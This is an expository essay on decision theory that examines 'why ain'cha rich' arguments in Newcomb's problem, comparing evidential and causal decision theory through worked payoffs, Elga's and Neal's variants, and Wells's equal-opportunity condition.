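# Why-ain'cha-rich arguments: whether higher accumulated reward shows better decisions or better opportunities

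## Newcomb's problem and two ways to value a choice

A why-ain'cha-rich argument infers that a decision rule is rational from the fact that its followers end up richer, on average, than followers of a rival rule. Such arguments come from decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and aims ought to choose, and in particular from a long dispute over Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Followers of the two leading theories of rational choice make opposite choices in it, and many on each side find their own choice obvious.

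### Acts, states and expected utility

Decision theorists usually describe a choice by listing the acts open to the agent, the states the world might be in, and the outcome of each act in each state. Each outcome has a utility, a number that measures how much the agent wants it. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The standard rule is to choose an act with the highest expected utility.

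Whether a student passes an exam depends on whether she studies. She would therefore be reasoning badly if she decided to go out on the grounds that studying wastes an evening whether she is going to pass or fail. Her argument is that going out *dominates* studying, meaning that it has the better outcome in every state. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives figures for this example. Passing is worth 5 to her if she goes out and 1 if she studies, while failing is worth −2 if she goes out and −8 if she studies. Her chance of passing is 90% if she studies and 20% if she goes out. Studying therefore has the higher expected utility, at 0.1 compared with −0.6 for going out.

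So dominance reasoning is reliable only where the states do not depend on the acts. A state can depend on an act causally, meaning the act helps bring it about, or only evidentially, meaning the act is a sign of it. Studying is both a cause and a sign of passing, which is why nobody disputes the student's case. In Newcomb's problem, the state depends on the act evidentially but not causally.

### The problem

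An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Yesterday a predictor forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he forecast one-boxing and left it empty if he forecast two-boxing. He is right 90% of the time, whichever way she chooses, and nothing she does now can change what he did yesterday. She knows all this, and she cares only about money.

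| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The 90% figure here means that nine in ten one-boxers find the million and nine in ten two-boxers find an empty box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* instead uses the figure for the probability that the agent one-boxes given that the predictor forecast one-boxing, and likewise for two-boxing. The two readings coincide if the predictor makes each forecast equally often, but otherwise they differ. For example, if a predictor forecast one-boxing only one time in ten, and each kind of forecast was right 90% of the time, just half of the one-boxers would find the million.

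### Two formulas

Both theories can start from the same set of possible *circumstances*. A circumstance is a full specification of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, takes the notion from David Lewis, who called it a "dependency hypothesis". In a simple case, a circumstance lists what would follow from each option. Lewis also allowed for chancy worlds, as Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, and there the list gives the chances of various outcomes for each option. Newcomb's problem has two relevant circumstances. In one, one-boxing would pay $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. In the other, one-boxing would pay nothing and two-boxing $1,000. The agent has no influence over which circumstance she is in.

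Let A be an option, K a circumstance, P the agent's degrees of belief, and u(AK) the utility of the outcome that A would have in K. Utility here is simply dollars. The *evidential value* of A is

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) · u(AK)

and its *causal value* is

U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(AK)

where each sum runs over all the circumstances. The formulas differ in one place. For V the agent weights each circumstance by its probability given that she chooses A; for U she weights it by its probability full stop. Where her choice is no evidence about her circumstance, P(K | A) equals P(K) and the two values agree, as they do in most of life.

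Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose an option with the highest V. Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose an option with the highest U. It has several versions, which agree in ordinary cases. Evidentialists would not define V in terms of circumstances, because that notion is causal and they want to keep causation out of the theory, but Wells notes that their own definition gives the same numbers. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who published the distinction in 1978, described V as a measure of news value. An option has a high V if learning that one was about to take it would be good news. U measures how well the option serves one's ends, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls the option's efficacy.

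For an evidential reasoner the sums in Newcomb's problem are:

V(one-boxing) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

One-boxing has a much higher V than two-boxing, and it would still have the higher V with a far less accurate predictor. Lewis shows in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that one-boxing has the higher V whenever the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. A predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time meets this condition.

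A causal reasoner needs no figure for the predictor at all. Let x be her probability that the opaque box is full. Then:

U(one-boxing) = x × $1,000,000

U(two-boxing) = x × $1,001,000 + (1 − x) × $1,000 = x × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields exactly $1,000 more whatever x is. This is the student's dominance argument again, but causal reasoners hold that it avoids the earlier flaw because here the act has no effect on the state.

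### What each side sees in the numbers

The case for two-boxing can also be made with a more everyday example. Suppose the agent has a friend who helped the predictor fill the boxes, knows what is in the opaque one, and has agreed to signal which choice would pay more. The friend will signal "take both" whether the opaque box is empty or full, because taking both yields an extra thousand either way. The agent therefore knows what a fully informed and well-meaning adviser would tell her, and she can act on that advice even if she has no such friend. Lewis, a two-boxer, denied that the agent chooses between a million and a thousand. On his view, the million is either there or not, and her only real choice is whether to take the thousand as well.

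One-boxers are not persuaded by the case for taking both boxes. The agent wants only money, and a person who takes one box is very likely to leave with a million dollars, while a person who takes both is very likely to leave with a thousand. One-boxers think a theory of practical rationality should be about getting what one wants, so it seems perverse to them to call a choice rational when the agent herself expects to leave with far less money if she makes it.

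Some people change sides when the example changes. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. An agent values smoking at 1 and being free of cancer at 10, and she puts the probability of cancer at 80% given that she smokes and 20% given that she does not. The evidential value of smoking is then −7 and that of abstaining is −2, even though abstaining would not prevent cancer. To many people, abstaining for this reason looks like suppressing bad news. Evidentialists answer that a realistic smoker already feels the desire to smoke, and that once she takes this into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about the gene. If so, V and U both favour smoking. This answer weakens the example as a case against evidential decision theory, but it does not apply to Newcomb's problem as stated, where the choice remains strong evidence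 about what is in the box.

### From one payoff to the long run

Claims about who ends up richer can refer to several quantities that are easy to confuse. A single payoff is the amount one round of the problem pays, which is one of the four amounts in the table. A long-run average is the total an agent has collected over many rounds, divided by the number of rounds. Both are *realised* reward, meaning money the agent actually received. An agent can calculate an expected return before any round takes place, and it need not equal any possible payoff. For example, the expected return from one-boxing is $900,000, but no one-boxer receives that amount in a single round.

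If the rounds are independent and the probabilities are the same in each, the law of large numbers implies that the probability of the average return differing from the expected return by more than any given margin shrinks towards zero as the rounds accumulate. Suppose a bet costs £0.40 and pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads. Its expected return is a gain of £0.10, although each toss brings either a gain of £0.60 or a loss of £0.40. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the convergence is quick, and after 1,000 tosses the proportion of tails lies between 45% and 55% with probability 0.999. Someone who bought the bet on every toss would then almost certainly be ahead.

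Wells imagines two agents, Eva and Casey, who face Newcomb's problem once a month for many months. Eva always one-boxes and Casey always two-boxes. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, Eva finds the million in about nine rounds out of ten and averages about $900,000 per round, while Casey finds it in about one round out of ten and averages about $101,000. These averages match the evidential values of the two choices. V predicts what people who make a choice will collect on average because it weights the million by the probability that the box is full given that choice, which is also how often those people find it full.

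U serves a different purpose, as we can see by calculating what each agent would have averaged over her own rounds if she had made the other choice and the contents of the boxes had stayed the same.

| | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Eva's rounds (box full in 90%) | **$900,000** | $901,000 |
| Casey's rounds (box full in 10%) | $100,000 | **$101,000** |

The bold figures show the money the two women actually get. Nobody disputes the numbers in the table, but an evidential reasoner compares the two bold figures, while a causal reasoner compares the figures within each row. In both rows, two-boxing is better by $1,000.

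The law of large numbers makes convergence overwhelmingly probable but not certain, and it requires the rounds to resemble one another. An investor who repeatedly stakes everything she owns on ventures with a 20% chance of a tenfold return has an expected return of twice her stake on each, yet the probability that she is bankrupt after ten rounds is more than 99.9999%. Once she has lost her stake, she no longer faces the same problem. The law alone also does not imply that an agent who will choose only once, as with most careers and marriages, should care about the average of a series that will never take place.

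Repetition could also change the problem. If Casey expected to play again next month, against a predictor who studied her record, she might one-box today to bring about a full box later. A causal reasoner could then favour one-boxing because of that effect. Wells rules this out by stipulating that the agent always believes she is making a one-off decision, and that between rounds she forgets all earlier decisions and their results. She therefore faces the original problem each month, and only an onlooker sees the rounds as a series.

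### Acts and policies

Eva's taking one box this month is an act. Her *policy* is the rule that determines what she does, or the probability that she takes each option, in every decision situation she may face. A policy may come from a resolution, a habit or, in an artificial agent, training. The distinction matters in Newcomb's problem because the predictor makes his forecast before the agent acts, so he has to base it on something that already exists, such as the agent's disposition to take one box or two.

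A causal reasoner can therefore approve of the one-boxing policy but disapprove of the one-boxing act. Suppose she could settle her disposition before the forecast, and the predictor would respond to it with his usual reliability. Adopting the disposition to one-box would then help cause the million to be there, so its causal value is $900,000, against $101,000 for the disposition to two-box. Once the forecast is made, taking the second box still adds $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on causal decision theory offers this as a way to reconcile the two camps: a rational person would prepare for the problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box, even though the resulting act is irrational. Proponents of logical decision theory, which the Alignment Forum's article *Newcomb's Problem* introduces, reject this separation. They hold that an agent should decide as though she were choosing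 the output of her own decision algorithm. The forecast and the act both depend on that output, so they one-box.

Money accumulated over many months reflects a policy rather than a single act. Eva's policy earns almost nine times as much as Casey's, and both could have worked that out before the first round. This raises the question of whether a policy that always earns more shows better decisions or better opportunities.

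## Three forms of the argument from riches

One-boxers think that Eva is rich because she chooses well. Gibbard and Harper gave an early two-boxer reply in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). They argued that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards the irrationality he predicts, irrational people will do well. The argument got its name from Lewis, who in 1981 reported that one-boxers taunted two-boxers like him with "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" He answered that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. He also changed Gibbard and Harper's wording to say that the predictor *pre-rewards* irrationality. The money is in place before anyone chooses, and "reward" might suggest that one-boxing put it there.

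### Why Lewis found no taunt to return

Lewis wanted to know whether one-boxers would have to accept this moral too. They would if a predictor could enrich exactly the people who choose irrationally by one-boxers' standards, as Newcomb's predictor does by two-boxers' standards. So Lewis imagined a predictor who fills the opaque box if and only if he forecasts the choice with the lower evidential value V, and who convinces the agent that his forecast is almost certainly correct.

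Suppose that one-boxing has the lower V. The predictor then fills the box for people he expects to one-box, so one-boxing is strong evidence that the box contains a million. That gives one-boxing the higher V, which contradicts the supposition. The same contradiction follows if two-boxing has the lower V. If the two choices have equal V, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves a million. But then two-boxing is worth $1,000 and one-boxing is worth nothing, so their V is not equal. Lewis concluded that no such predictor is possible.

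Some people objected that an evidential reasoner might be certain that she will make the choice with the higher V, infer that there is no million for her, and take both boxes to get the thousand. The predictor would then be rewarding one-boxing in advance, and she regards one-boxing as irrational. Lewis replied that someone who is certain what she will do has stopped deliberating, and that the distinction between evidentially rational and irrational acts no longer applies to her.

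He regretfully called the result a standoff. One-boxers can consistently hold that their millions prove a great deal, and two-boxers that those millions prove nothing. Philosophers still disagree. Jack Spencer's review of the essay collection *Newcomb's Problem* cites a survey in which roughly 55% of respondents took a stand on the problem. Of these, about 40% were one-boxers and 60% two-boxers.

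The missing taunt is weaker support for one-boxing than it may appear, because it follows from the definition of V, which rises with any evidence that riches accompany a choice. An evidential reasoner who knows which choice the predictor has richly pre-rewarded will therefore make that choice, but whether she is right to do so is the point in dispute. Lewis's proof also does not rule out other ways for evidential reasoners to end up poor. Lewis allowed that they may be surprised, and Wells points out that they might lose money in a problem where no single choice is richly pre-rewarded.

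### The case for one-boxing without the million

The taunt is most persuasive when the prize is more familiar than a million dollars. Elga (2020) makes this case in a short play, *Newcomb University*. Professor Causey, a causal reasoner, is showing a potential donor named Neutra around his laboratory, and he puts his finger into every electrical outlet they pass, getting a painful shock each time. He explains that he does this to reduce the shocks he gets. A scanner in each outlet reads the brain of anyone who approaches, predicts whether that person will touch it, and sets the outlet to one of two programs.

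| | Scanner forecast a touch | Scanner forecast no touch |
|---|---|---|
| Touching the outlet | Ordinary shock | Pleasant melody |
| Leaving it alone | Slightly stronger shock | Nothing |

Causey's reasoning is the dominance argument for two-boxing, since touching has the better outcome in both columns and the outlet's program is set before he acts. Yet as far as he knows, nobody has ever heard the melody or received the stronger shock. The people who get shocked are the experts in avoiding shocks, while cats leave the outlets alone after one shock and most new students, who have not yet taken his course in causal decision theory, walk past unharmed.

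Causal reasoners may object that Causey's outlets look like ordinary ones, so people who imagine the scene forget how they work. One-boxers can reply that touching an ordinary outlet is foolish because people who touch one usually get a shock and people who leave it alone do not, and that the same is true in Causey's building. Elga quotes Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends evidential decision theory, as claiming that one-boxing will enrich us as surely as fire will burn. If such a reliable pattern is reason enough to keep away from fire, one-boxers see no reason to ignore it when it involves boxes. Causal reasoners will answer that such patterns normally guide us because they show what causes what. In Newcomb's problem the agent already knows what causes what, so she can learn nothing more from the pattern about the effects of her choice.

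Elga's second scene raises a problem for evidential reasoning instead. Professor Evidentia, an evidential reasoner, prepares to fire a stun gun at Neutra for Neutra's own good. Last week a device forecast whether Evidentia would shock Neutra today, and if it forecast that she would refrain, it gave Neutra twenty shocks. Firing the gun is therefore strong evidence that Neutra will have suffered one shock in total instead of twenty, although it adds a shock whatever happened last week. Neutra remembers last week and tries to tell Evidentia about it, but Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears. If she learned what had happened, she would see no point in firing, whatever it was. The device would have predicted this and given Neutra the twenty shocks.

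Neutra decides that both professors are irrational. Elga disagrees because the two situations have the same structure, so anyone who thinks Causey should leave the outlets alone should also think Evidentia should fire. He suspects that incidental details mislead us in at least one of the cases. For example, readers may doubt that the outlets contain scanners or that the device on Evidentia's ceiling is more than a smoke detector, and given enough doubt, both theories would imply that both professors are irrational. On his view, a full defence of either theory must also explain why the opposing intuition is tempting. Causey's sore finger does not settle the dispute by itself, so one-boxers need premises that connect it to a conclusion about rationality.

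### The foreseeability version

Ahmed and Huw Price gave such premises in a 2012 paper. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, reports their argument in nearly these words:

1. In Newcomb's problem, the average return to one-boxing exceeds the average return to two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. Causal decision theory therefore commits anyone who faces the problem to the foreseeably worse option.

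Ahmed and Price infer that one-boxing is rational. Their inference needs a further principle, roughly that if everyone knows one strategy will do better on average than another, it is rational to follow the better one.

Nobody disputes the first two steps. The third is less straightforward, because an average describes a group, while the agent has to choose for herself. In *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post on Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Schwarz (2021) notes that everyone can see that people who fly first class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but it would be silly to book a first-class seat in order to be rich. An evidential reasoner can explain this by pointing out that a traveller usually knows how much money she has, so she would learn nothing new about her wealth by booking the seat.

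Ahmed builds this thought into the argument by counting an outcome as foreseeable only if the agent could foresee it on the evidence she has when she chooses. This restriction also helps him with cases in which evidential reasoners end up poorer than their rivals, such as a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes and Frank Arntzenius's betting case. In the original Newcomb problem, the agent cannot see into the opaque box, so the restriction does not undermine step 3.

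However, it also makes the argument harder to distinguish from the theory it supports. The agent foresees a million if she one-boxes because she works out how probable a full box is *given* that she one-boxes. To evaluate her choice by this figure is to evaluate it by V. Schwarz concludes that the argument now assumes evidential decision theory. After all, a causal reasoner can foresee that one-boxing will leave her $1,000 poorer than two-boxing would have, whatever the box contains, and in this sense one-boxing is the foreseeably worse option.

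Ahmed accepts that two-boxing is best given the agent's situation, but he thinks this is irrelevant. In his view, causal reasoners merely intuit that rationality depends on what would have happened otherwise, and they keep this intuition despite overwhelming evidence that people who follow it do consistently worse. Schwarz replies that evidential reasoners also rely on an intuition, and give up a guaranteed thousand dollars for it. Neither clearly wins this exchange, because Ahmed takes "worse" to mean poorer than other people, while Schwarz takes it to mean poorer than one could have been.

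Weatherson instead attacks the final principle, that the strategy that foreseeably earns more is always the rational one. If this is true, evidential decision theory should pass the same test in other problems. He constructs a game in which evidential reasoners foreseeably earn less than followers of one version of causal decision theory. He uses the game to challenge the principle, not to reject evidential decision theory. He argues that almost any two theories will each earn more than the other in some problem, so the principle would count against both.

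### The expected-return version

Another version leaves out what everyone can see and appeals directly to expected returns. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, describes the claim that one-boxing maximises expected return as probably the most popular argument against causal decision theory. Wells sets it out as follows:

- (A1) In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is the only option that maximises expected return.
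- (A2) It is rational to choose an option if and only if it maximises expected return.
- (A3) Therefore, one-boxing is the only rational option in Newcomb's problem.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but Wells objects that A2 assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. The expected returns, $900,000 and $101,000, are the evidential values of the two options, so A2 amounts to the claim that rational agents maximise V, which is evidential decision theory.

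If "expected return" means causal value U, a causal reasoner can accept A2, at least for an agent who wants only money. But A1 is then false, because two-boxing has the higher U. There is no single meaning of the phrase on which she has to grant both premises.

This version also does not use anyone's wealth as evidence. A1 follows by arithmetic from the description of the problem, and A2 is a general theory of rationality that one-boxers had hoped to support by pointing to their riches. The law of large numbers does not establish A2 either, because it does not imply that a rational agent chooses the option whose takers get the most on average.

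### The explanation version

Wells thinks one-boxers would do better to treat the wealth gap as a fact in need of explanation:

- (B1) In Newcomb's problem, evidential reasoners end up richer on average than causal reasoners.
- (B2) What best explains B1 is that the advice of evidential decision theory is rational, while that of causal decision theory is not.
- (B3) So evidential decision theory advises people rationally in Newcomb's problem, and causal decision theory advises them irrationally.

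As Wells notes, no experiment is needed to establish B1, because anyone who accepts the description of the problem has reason to accept B1. All the controversy is about B2.

The step from B2 to B3 is an inference to the best explanation, also called abduction, in which we accept a hypothesis because it explains some fact better than its rivals do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abduction, most philosophers agree that people use it often, in science and in everyday life, but they dispute its exact form and how far it justifies its conclusions. *Abductive Reasoning in Science* (Dellsén 2024) surveys several competing accounts. Some proponents infer that the best explanation is true, while others infer only that it is more probable. On the more cautious view, the wealth gap in Newcomb's problem would be some evidence for one-boxing, but not proof.

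Whichever account we prefer, the word "best" implies that there are rival explanations of the same data, as the textbook *Inferring and Explaining* points out. For example, smoking would explain the higher rate of lung cancer among smokers if it caused cancer, but so would a gene that caused both cancer and the desire to smoke. To infer that smoking is dangerous, we need some reason to think the gene is the poorer explanation. Igor Douven, in *The Art of Abduction*, judges explanations by virtues such as simplicity, scope and coherence with background knowledge. The last of these matters a great deal in Newcomb's problem, because the background knowledge includes how the money got into the box.

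B1 also reports a *difference* between two groups. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, or to one person rather than another, we have to cite something that differs between the two cases. In a standard example, untreated syphilis can cause paresis, a form of paralysis, though most people with untreated syphilis never develop it. If Smith had untreated syphilis and Jones never did, the syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis. If both men had it, something else must explain the difference, even though syphilis is still among the causes of Smith's paresis.

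Wells uses this rule against a defence of evidential decision theory. He describes a different problem, in which evidential reasoners do worse than causal reasoners. The defence is that evidential reasoners do worse only because they cannot bind themselves to a plan in advance. Wells argues that this inability cannot explain the difference, because causal reasoners in that problem cannot bind themselves either.

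The same rule eliminates several explanations of the gap between Eva and Casey. They want money equally, the prizes are the same, and the predictor is equally reliable about both, so none of these facts is enough to explain why Eva has more. Luck could explain a difference in a single month, but it is unlikely to explain a gap that persists over many. Eva and Casey do follow different advice, so the rule does not eliminate the explanation in B2.

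A difference in rationality can explain a difference in wealth because good advice tends to help people get what they want. Take the bet from the previous section, which costs £0.40 and pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads. After thousands of tosses, someone who always buys the bet will almost certainly be richer than someone who always declines it. Both have watched the same coin, and chance is a poor explanation of such a persistent gap. If money is all that either of them wants, it is reasonable to conclude that the buyer has been deciding well and the other person badly.

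This form of the argument helps one-boxers a good deal because they no longer have to assume a definition of rationality that their opponents reject. A causal reasoner denies A2, but she can agree that better decisions usually make people richer when other things are equal. She can therefore treat the wealth gap as possible evidence against her own theory, whereas she could answer the expected-return version just by rejecting a premise.

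In return, one-boxers have to show that other things are equal, or at least that the quality of their advice explains the gap better than any other difference between the two groups. A correlation between riches and one-boxing is not enough. Riches also correlate with first-class travel, but that is because rich people can afford the tickets. Two-boxers offer a rival explanation, that evidential reasoners usually find the opaque box full and causal reasoners usually find it empty. This is a real difference between the groups, and it fits everything we know about how the predictor filled the boxes. Unless one-boxers can show that this explanation is worse than theirs, they are not entitled to assert B2.

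## Unequal opportunity as the rival explanation

Two-boxers think Eva is richer than Casey because Eva usually finds the opaque box full. To find out when an explanation like this defeats an argument from riches, Wells describes two games in which hardly anyone disputes which choice is rational. The irrational choosers get rich in one game, and the rational choosers get rich in the other.

### Blue eyes and a fair coin

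The game *Bluecomb* has the boxes and prizes of Newcomb's problem, but a highly reliable observer of eye color replaces the predictor. The day before each game, he looks at the agent and puts the million in the opaque box if he judges that she has blue eyes, and leaves it empty otherwise. Two agents play once a month for many months. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes only the opaque box and usually collects $1,000,000, while Green, who has green eyes, always takes both boxes and usually collects $1,000.

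Blue gets rich despite choosing badly. She could have had another $1,000 every month by also taking the transparent box, whereas Green always takes all the money available. To turn the example into an argument from riches, Wells adds that people who one-box in Bluecomb tend to have blue eyes. He also invents an "insane theory" that recommends one-boxing and a "sane theory" that recommends two-boxing. Followers of the insane theory are then richer on average, and someone who applied the explanation version of the argument here would infer that the insane theory gives rational advice. The obviously better explanation is that its followers mostly have blue eyes, and the observer gives blue-eyed people a million dollars.

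In *Coin Toss*, a distributor has tossed a fair coin to decide whether to put a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice in a box. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Watson always takes it for free, and Dudley always pays.

| | Heads (check) | Tails (invoice) | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson takes the box for free | $6,000 | −$4,000 | $1,000 |
| Dudley buys the box | $3,000 | −$7,000 | −$2,000 |

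Dudley gets the check just as often as Watson. He loses money because he pays for something he could have for free, so the best explanation of the gap in their wealth is that Watson chooses well and Dudley chooses badly. Causal reasoners can therefore accept that riches can be evidence of good decisions, as long as they explain how Coin Toss differs from Bluecomb.

### The equal-opportunity condition

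An agent's reward depends on her choice and her circumstance, but she controls only the choice. We do not praise or blame people for the cards they are dealt. Wells concludes that comparing people's wealth helps us judge their decisions only if the comparison does not reflect systematic differences in their circumstances. The agents must have had an equal opportunity to succeed, meaning that they meet each circumstance equally often (the *equal-opportunity condition*).

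A little algebra shows why the condition matters. Suppose one group always chooses A and another always chooses B. Let f(K) be the proportion of rounds in which the first group meets circumstance K, and g(K) the proportion in which the second group does. The first group's average wealth minus the second's is

Σ f(K) · u(AK) − Σ g(K) · u(BK)

and we can rewrite this as

Σ f(K) · [u(AK) − u(BK)] + Σ [f(K) − g(K)] · u(BK)

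The first sum compares the two options in the same circumstances. The second sum compares the two groups' circumstances, holding the option fixed at B. If both groups meet each circumstance equally often, f(K) equals g(K) and the second sum is zero, so the whole gap comes from the choices.

In Coin Toss, the $3,000 gap between Watson and Dudley comes entirely from their choices. In Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, Eva averages $799,000 more than Casey. Their choices contribute −$1,000 to this gap, and their circumstances contribute $800,000.

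An evidential reasoner may complain that the condition rules out her argument from the start. If the predictor does better than chance, one-boxers will face a full box more often than two-boxers, so no version of the original problem can satisfy the condition. The complaint has some force, because a circumstance is by definition something the agent cannot causally influence, and evidentialists deny that causal influence is what matters. (Wells later builds a game, Newcomb Coin Toss, that is meant to satisfy the condition, and Gallow considers other ways of equalising opportunities.) However, evidentialists agree that Blue's riches do not show that she chose well, so they need to explain why Eva's riches should be treated differently.

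### Is a brain property like an eye colour?

Wells thinks there is no such reason. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans the agent's brain and fills the opaque box if and only if the scan finds a certain neural property, E. He is reliable because one-boxers tend to have E and two-boxers tend to lack it. Then we can explain Eva's wealth the same way as Blue's. She has E, and the predictor gives a million dollars to people who have E.

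The cases differ because Blue knows the colour of her eyes, while Eva does not know whether she has E. One-boxing gives Eva strong evidence that she has E, but it tells Blue nothing new about her eyes, so even an evidential reasoner would take both boxes in Blue's place. Wells therefore needs an invented theory that advises one-boxing in Bluecomb.

An evidential reasoner can use this difference to explain which comparisons of wealth she trusts. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes how one could estimate evidential values from data by watching similar agents face the same problem and recording what they observed, decided and received. Only agents who have observed the same things should be compared. Green should therefore compare herself with other people who know that their eyes are not blue, and among them the two-boxers are $1,000 richer. Casey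 cannot narrow the comparison this way because, before she chooses, she has no evidence that distinguishes her from Eva.

This gives an evidential reasoner a principled reason to two-box in Bluecomb and one-box in Newcomb's problem. But the reason depends on what the agents know, while the explanation version of the argument concerns what made them rich. In a Bluecomb without mirrors, nobody would know the colour of her own eyes, but everybody would know that one-boxers tend to have blue ones. An evidential reasoner would then take one box. One-boxers would still be rich because they have blue eyes, as in the original game. The evidential reasoner may be right to one-box, but she cannot use their wealth to show that she is.

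*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) illustrates the point with a predictor who needs no exotic technology. He sorts people into categories using facts such as their height, place of birth, brain volume and whether they have taken a philosophy course. He already knows how often people in each category one-box, because he deceived earlier participants into thinking they faced the real problem. In one example, 80% of participants fall into a large category, where 5% one-box, and 20% fall into a small category, where 55% one-box. The predictor fills the opaque box for everyone in the small category and for a random 13.9% of people in the large one. His forecasts are then correct for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. For a hundred participants, these figures imply the following averages.

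| | One-boxers | Their average | Two-boxers | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large category | 4 | $139,000 | 76 | $140,000 |
| Small category | 11 | $1,000,000 | 9 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | 15 | about $770,000 | 85 | about $231,000 |

In each category the two-boxers are $1,000 richer than the one-boxers. Overall, the one-boxers are more than three times as rich, because most of them belong to the small category, where everybody finds the million.

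A participant who knows her category and how the predictor treats it is in Blue's position. Her choice is no evidence about whether the box is full, so she should take both boxes under both theories, and Neal no longer counts this as a Newcomb problem. If she does not know her category, the probability that the box is full is 77% given that she one-boxes and 23% given that she two-boxes, and the theories conflict. The one-boxers are rich for the same reason in either case.

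Neal finds the same confusion in a story that other philosophers told to mock two-boxers. A philosophy graduate student on a game show learns that an oracle has predicted her choice after asking only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. But she knows that nearly all philosophy graduate students take both boxes, so she can infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Taking both boxes is then the right decision on either theory, even though she looks foolish next to the previous contestant, who won a million dollars.

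In a further variant, which Neal calls the impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor makes a single forecast for a whole population. He fills everyone's opaque box if he has found that most people one-box, and nobody's if he has found that most two-box. The participants do not know what he found, so each takes her own choice as evidence of what the majority does. One-boxers therefore expect to be rich and two-boxers to be poor. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, which satisfies the equal-opportunity condition. Two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, so a one-boxer has no grounds to taunt her two-boxing neighbours for being poorer.

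### Three causal structures

One-boxers can still object that eye colour and height have little to do with how an agent makes decisions, while a property that a brain scan uses to predict her decisions might have a lot to do with it. Whether the agent's opportunities and her policy are rival explanations of her wealth depends on how they are causally connected.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) offers a way to ask this precisely. Sjölander represents a decision problem as a list of equations, each giving the causes of one variable, and treats the agent's decision theory as one of the variables. To see what would follow if a variable had a certain value, we replace its equation with that value and leave the other equations alone. Sjölander measures how well a decision theory performs by imposing it on a whole population in this way, as education might. We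 can do the same for a single agent. Suppose someone changes her policy from two-boxing to one-boxing before the predictor makes his forecast, and nothing else changes except as a result of the new policy.

| What the predictor rewards | What determines the agent's policy | Effect of switching her to one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| A trait unrelated to her policy | Other causes | She loses $1,000 |
| A trait that also shapes her policy | The trait and other causes | She loses $1,000 |
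| Her policy itself | Other causes | She gains $799,000 on average |

The last figure assumes that the predictor is right 90% of the time.

If eye colour has no connection with policy, one-boxers and two-boxers in a large population will find the million equally often, and the two-boxers will be slightly richer. Any wealth gap in favour of a one-boxer, such as the gap between Blue and Green, is then entirely due to opportunity. To get a gap between groups, Wells has to suppose that one-boxers tend to have blue eyes. In a large population, that correlation would need a cause. For example, one-boxing and blue eyes might both be common in families from a certain region. The policy and the reward would then have a common cause, although blue eyes would still not influence anyone's choice.

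The clearest example is Neal's version of the smoking case. Evidential reasoners could answer the original by saying that a smoker already notices her desire to smoke. In Neal's version, everybody has that desire and knows that smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion causes the cancer and also makes people more likely to follow a decision rule, such as causal decision theory, that tells them to smoke. People who follow evidential decision theory abstain and are healthier on average. They can taunt a dying causal reasoner by asking why she is dying if she is so smart, and she can reply that she has the lesion through no fault of her own.

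Her reply seems right. Smokers and abstainers do follow different advice, but that difference has no effect on who gets cancer. Opportunity and policy are rival explanations here because the trait accounts for both the policy and the reward. Once we hold the trait fixed, the policy has only its small direct effect on the reward. Likewise, in the table of Neal's two categories, the one-boxers' advantage disappears when we compare people in the same category.

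Some philosophers doubt that the example is possible. Ahmed, in a passage of his 2014 book that Neal quotes, calls it absurd to suppose that a lesion could cause smoking by affecting people's decision rules, because it would then have to cause smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation. Ellery Eells, another evidentialist, argued that a lesion could not change which rule a *rational* person follows. Neal answers Ahmed by stipulating that everyone has heard of the correlation, and answers Eells by pointing out that intelligent people have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for decades, so at least some of them must be following the wrong rule despite careful thought. I find no flaw in either answer as a defence of the example's coherence, though

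Neal concedes that the story is far-fetched and that it is less clear whether the abstainers "could have done better", since in this story the ability to reason well about smoking is partly a symptom of the lesion.

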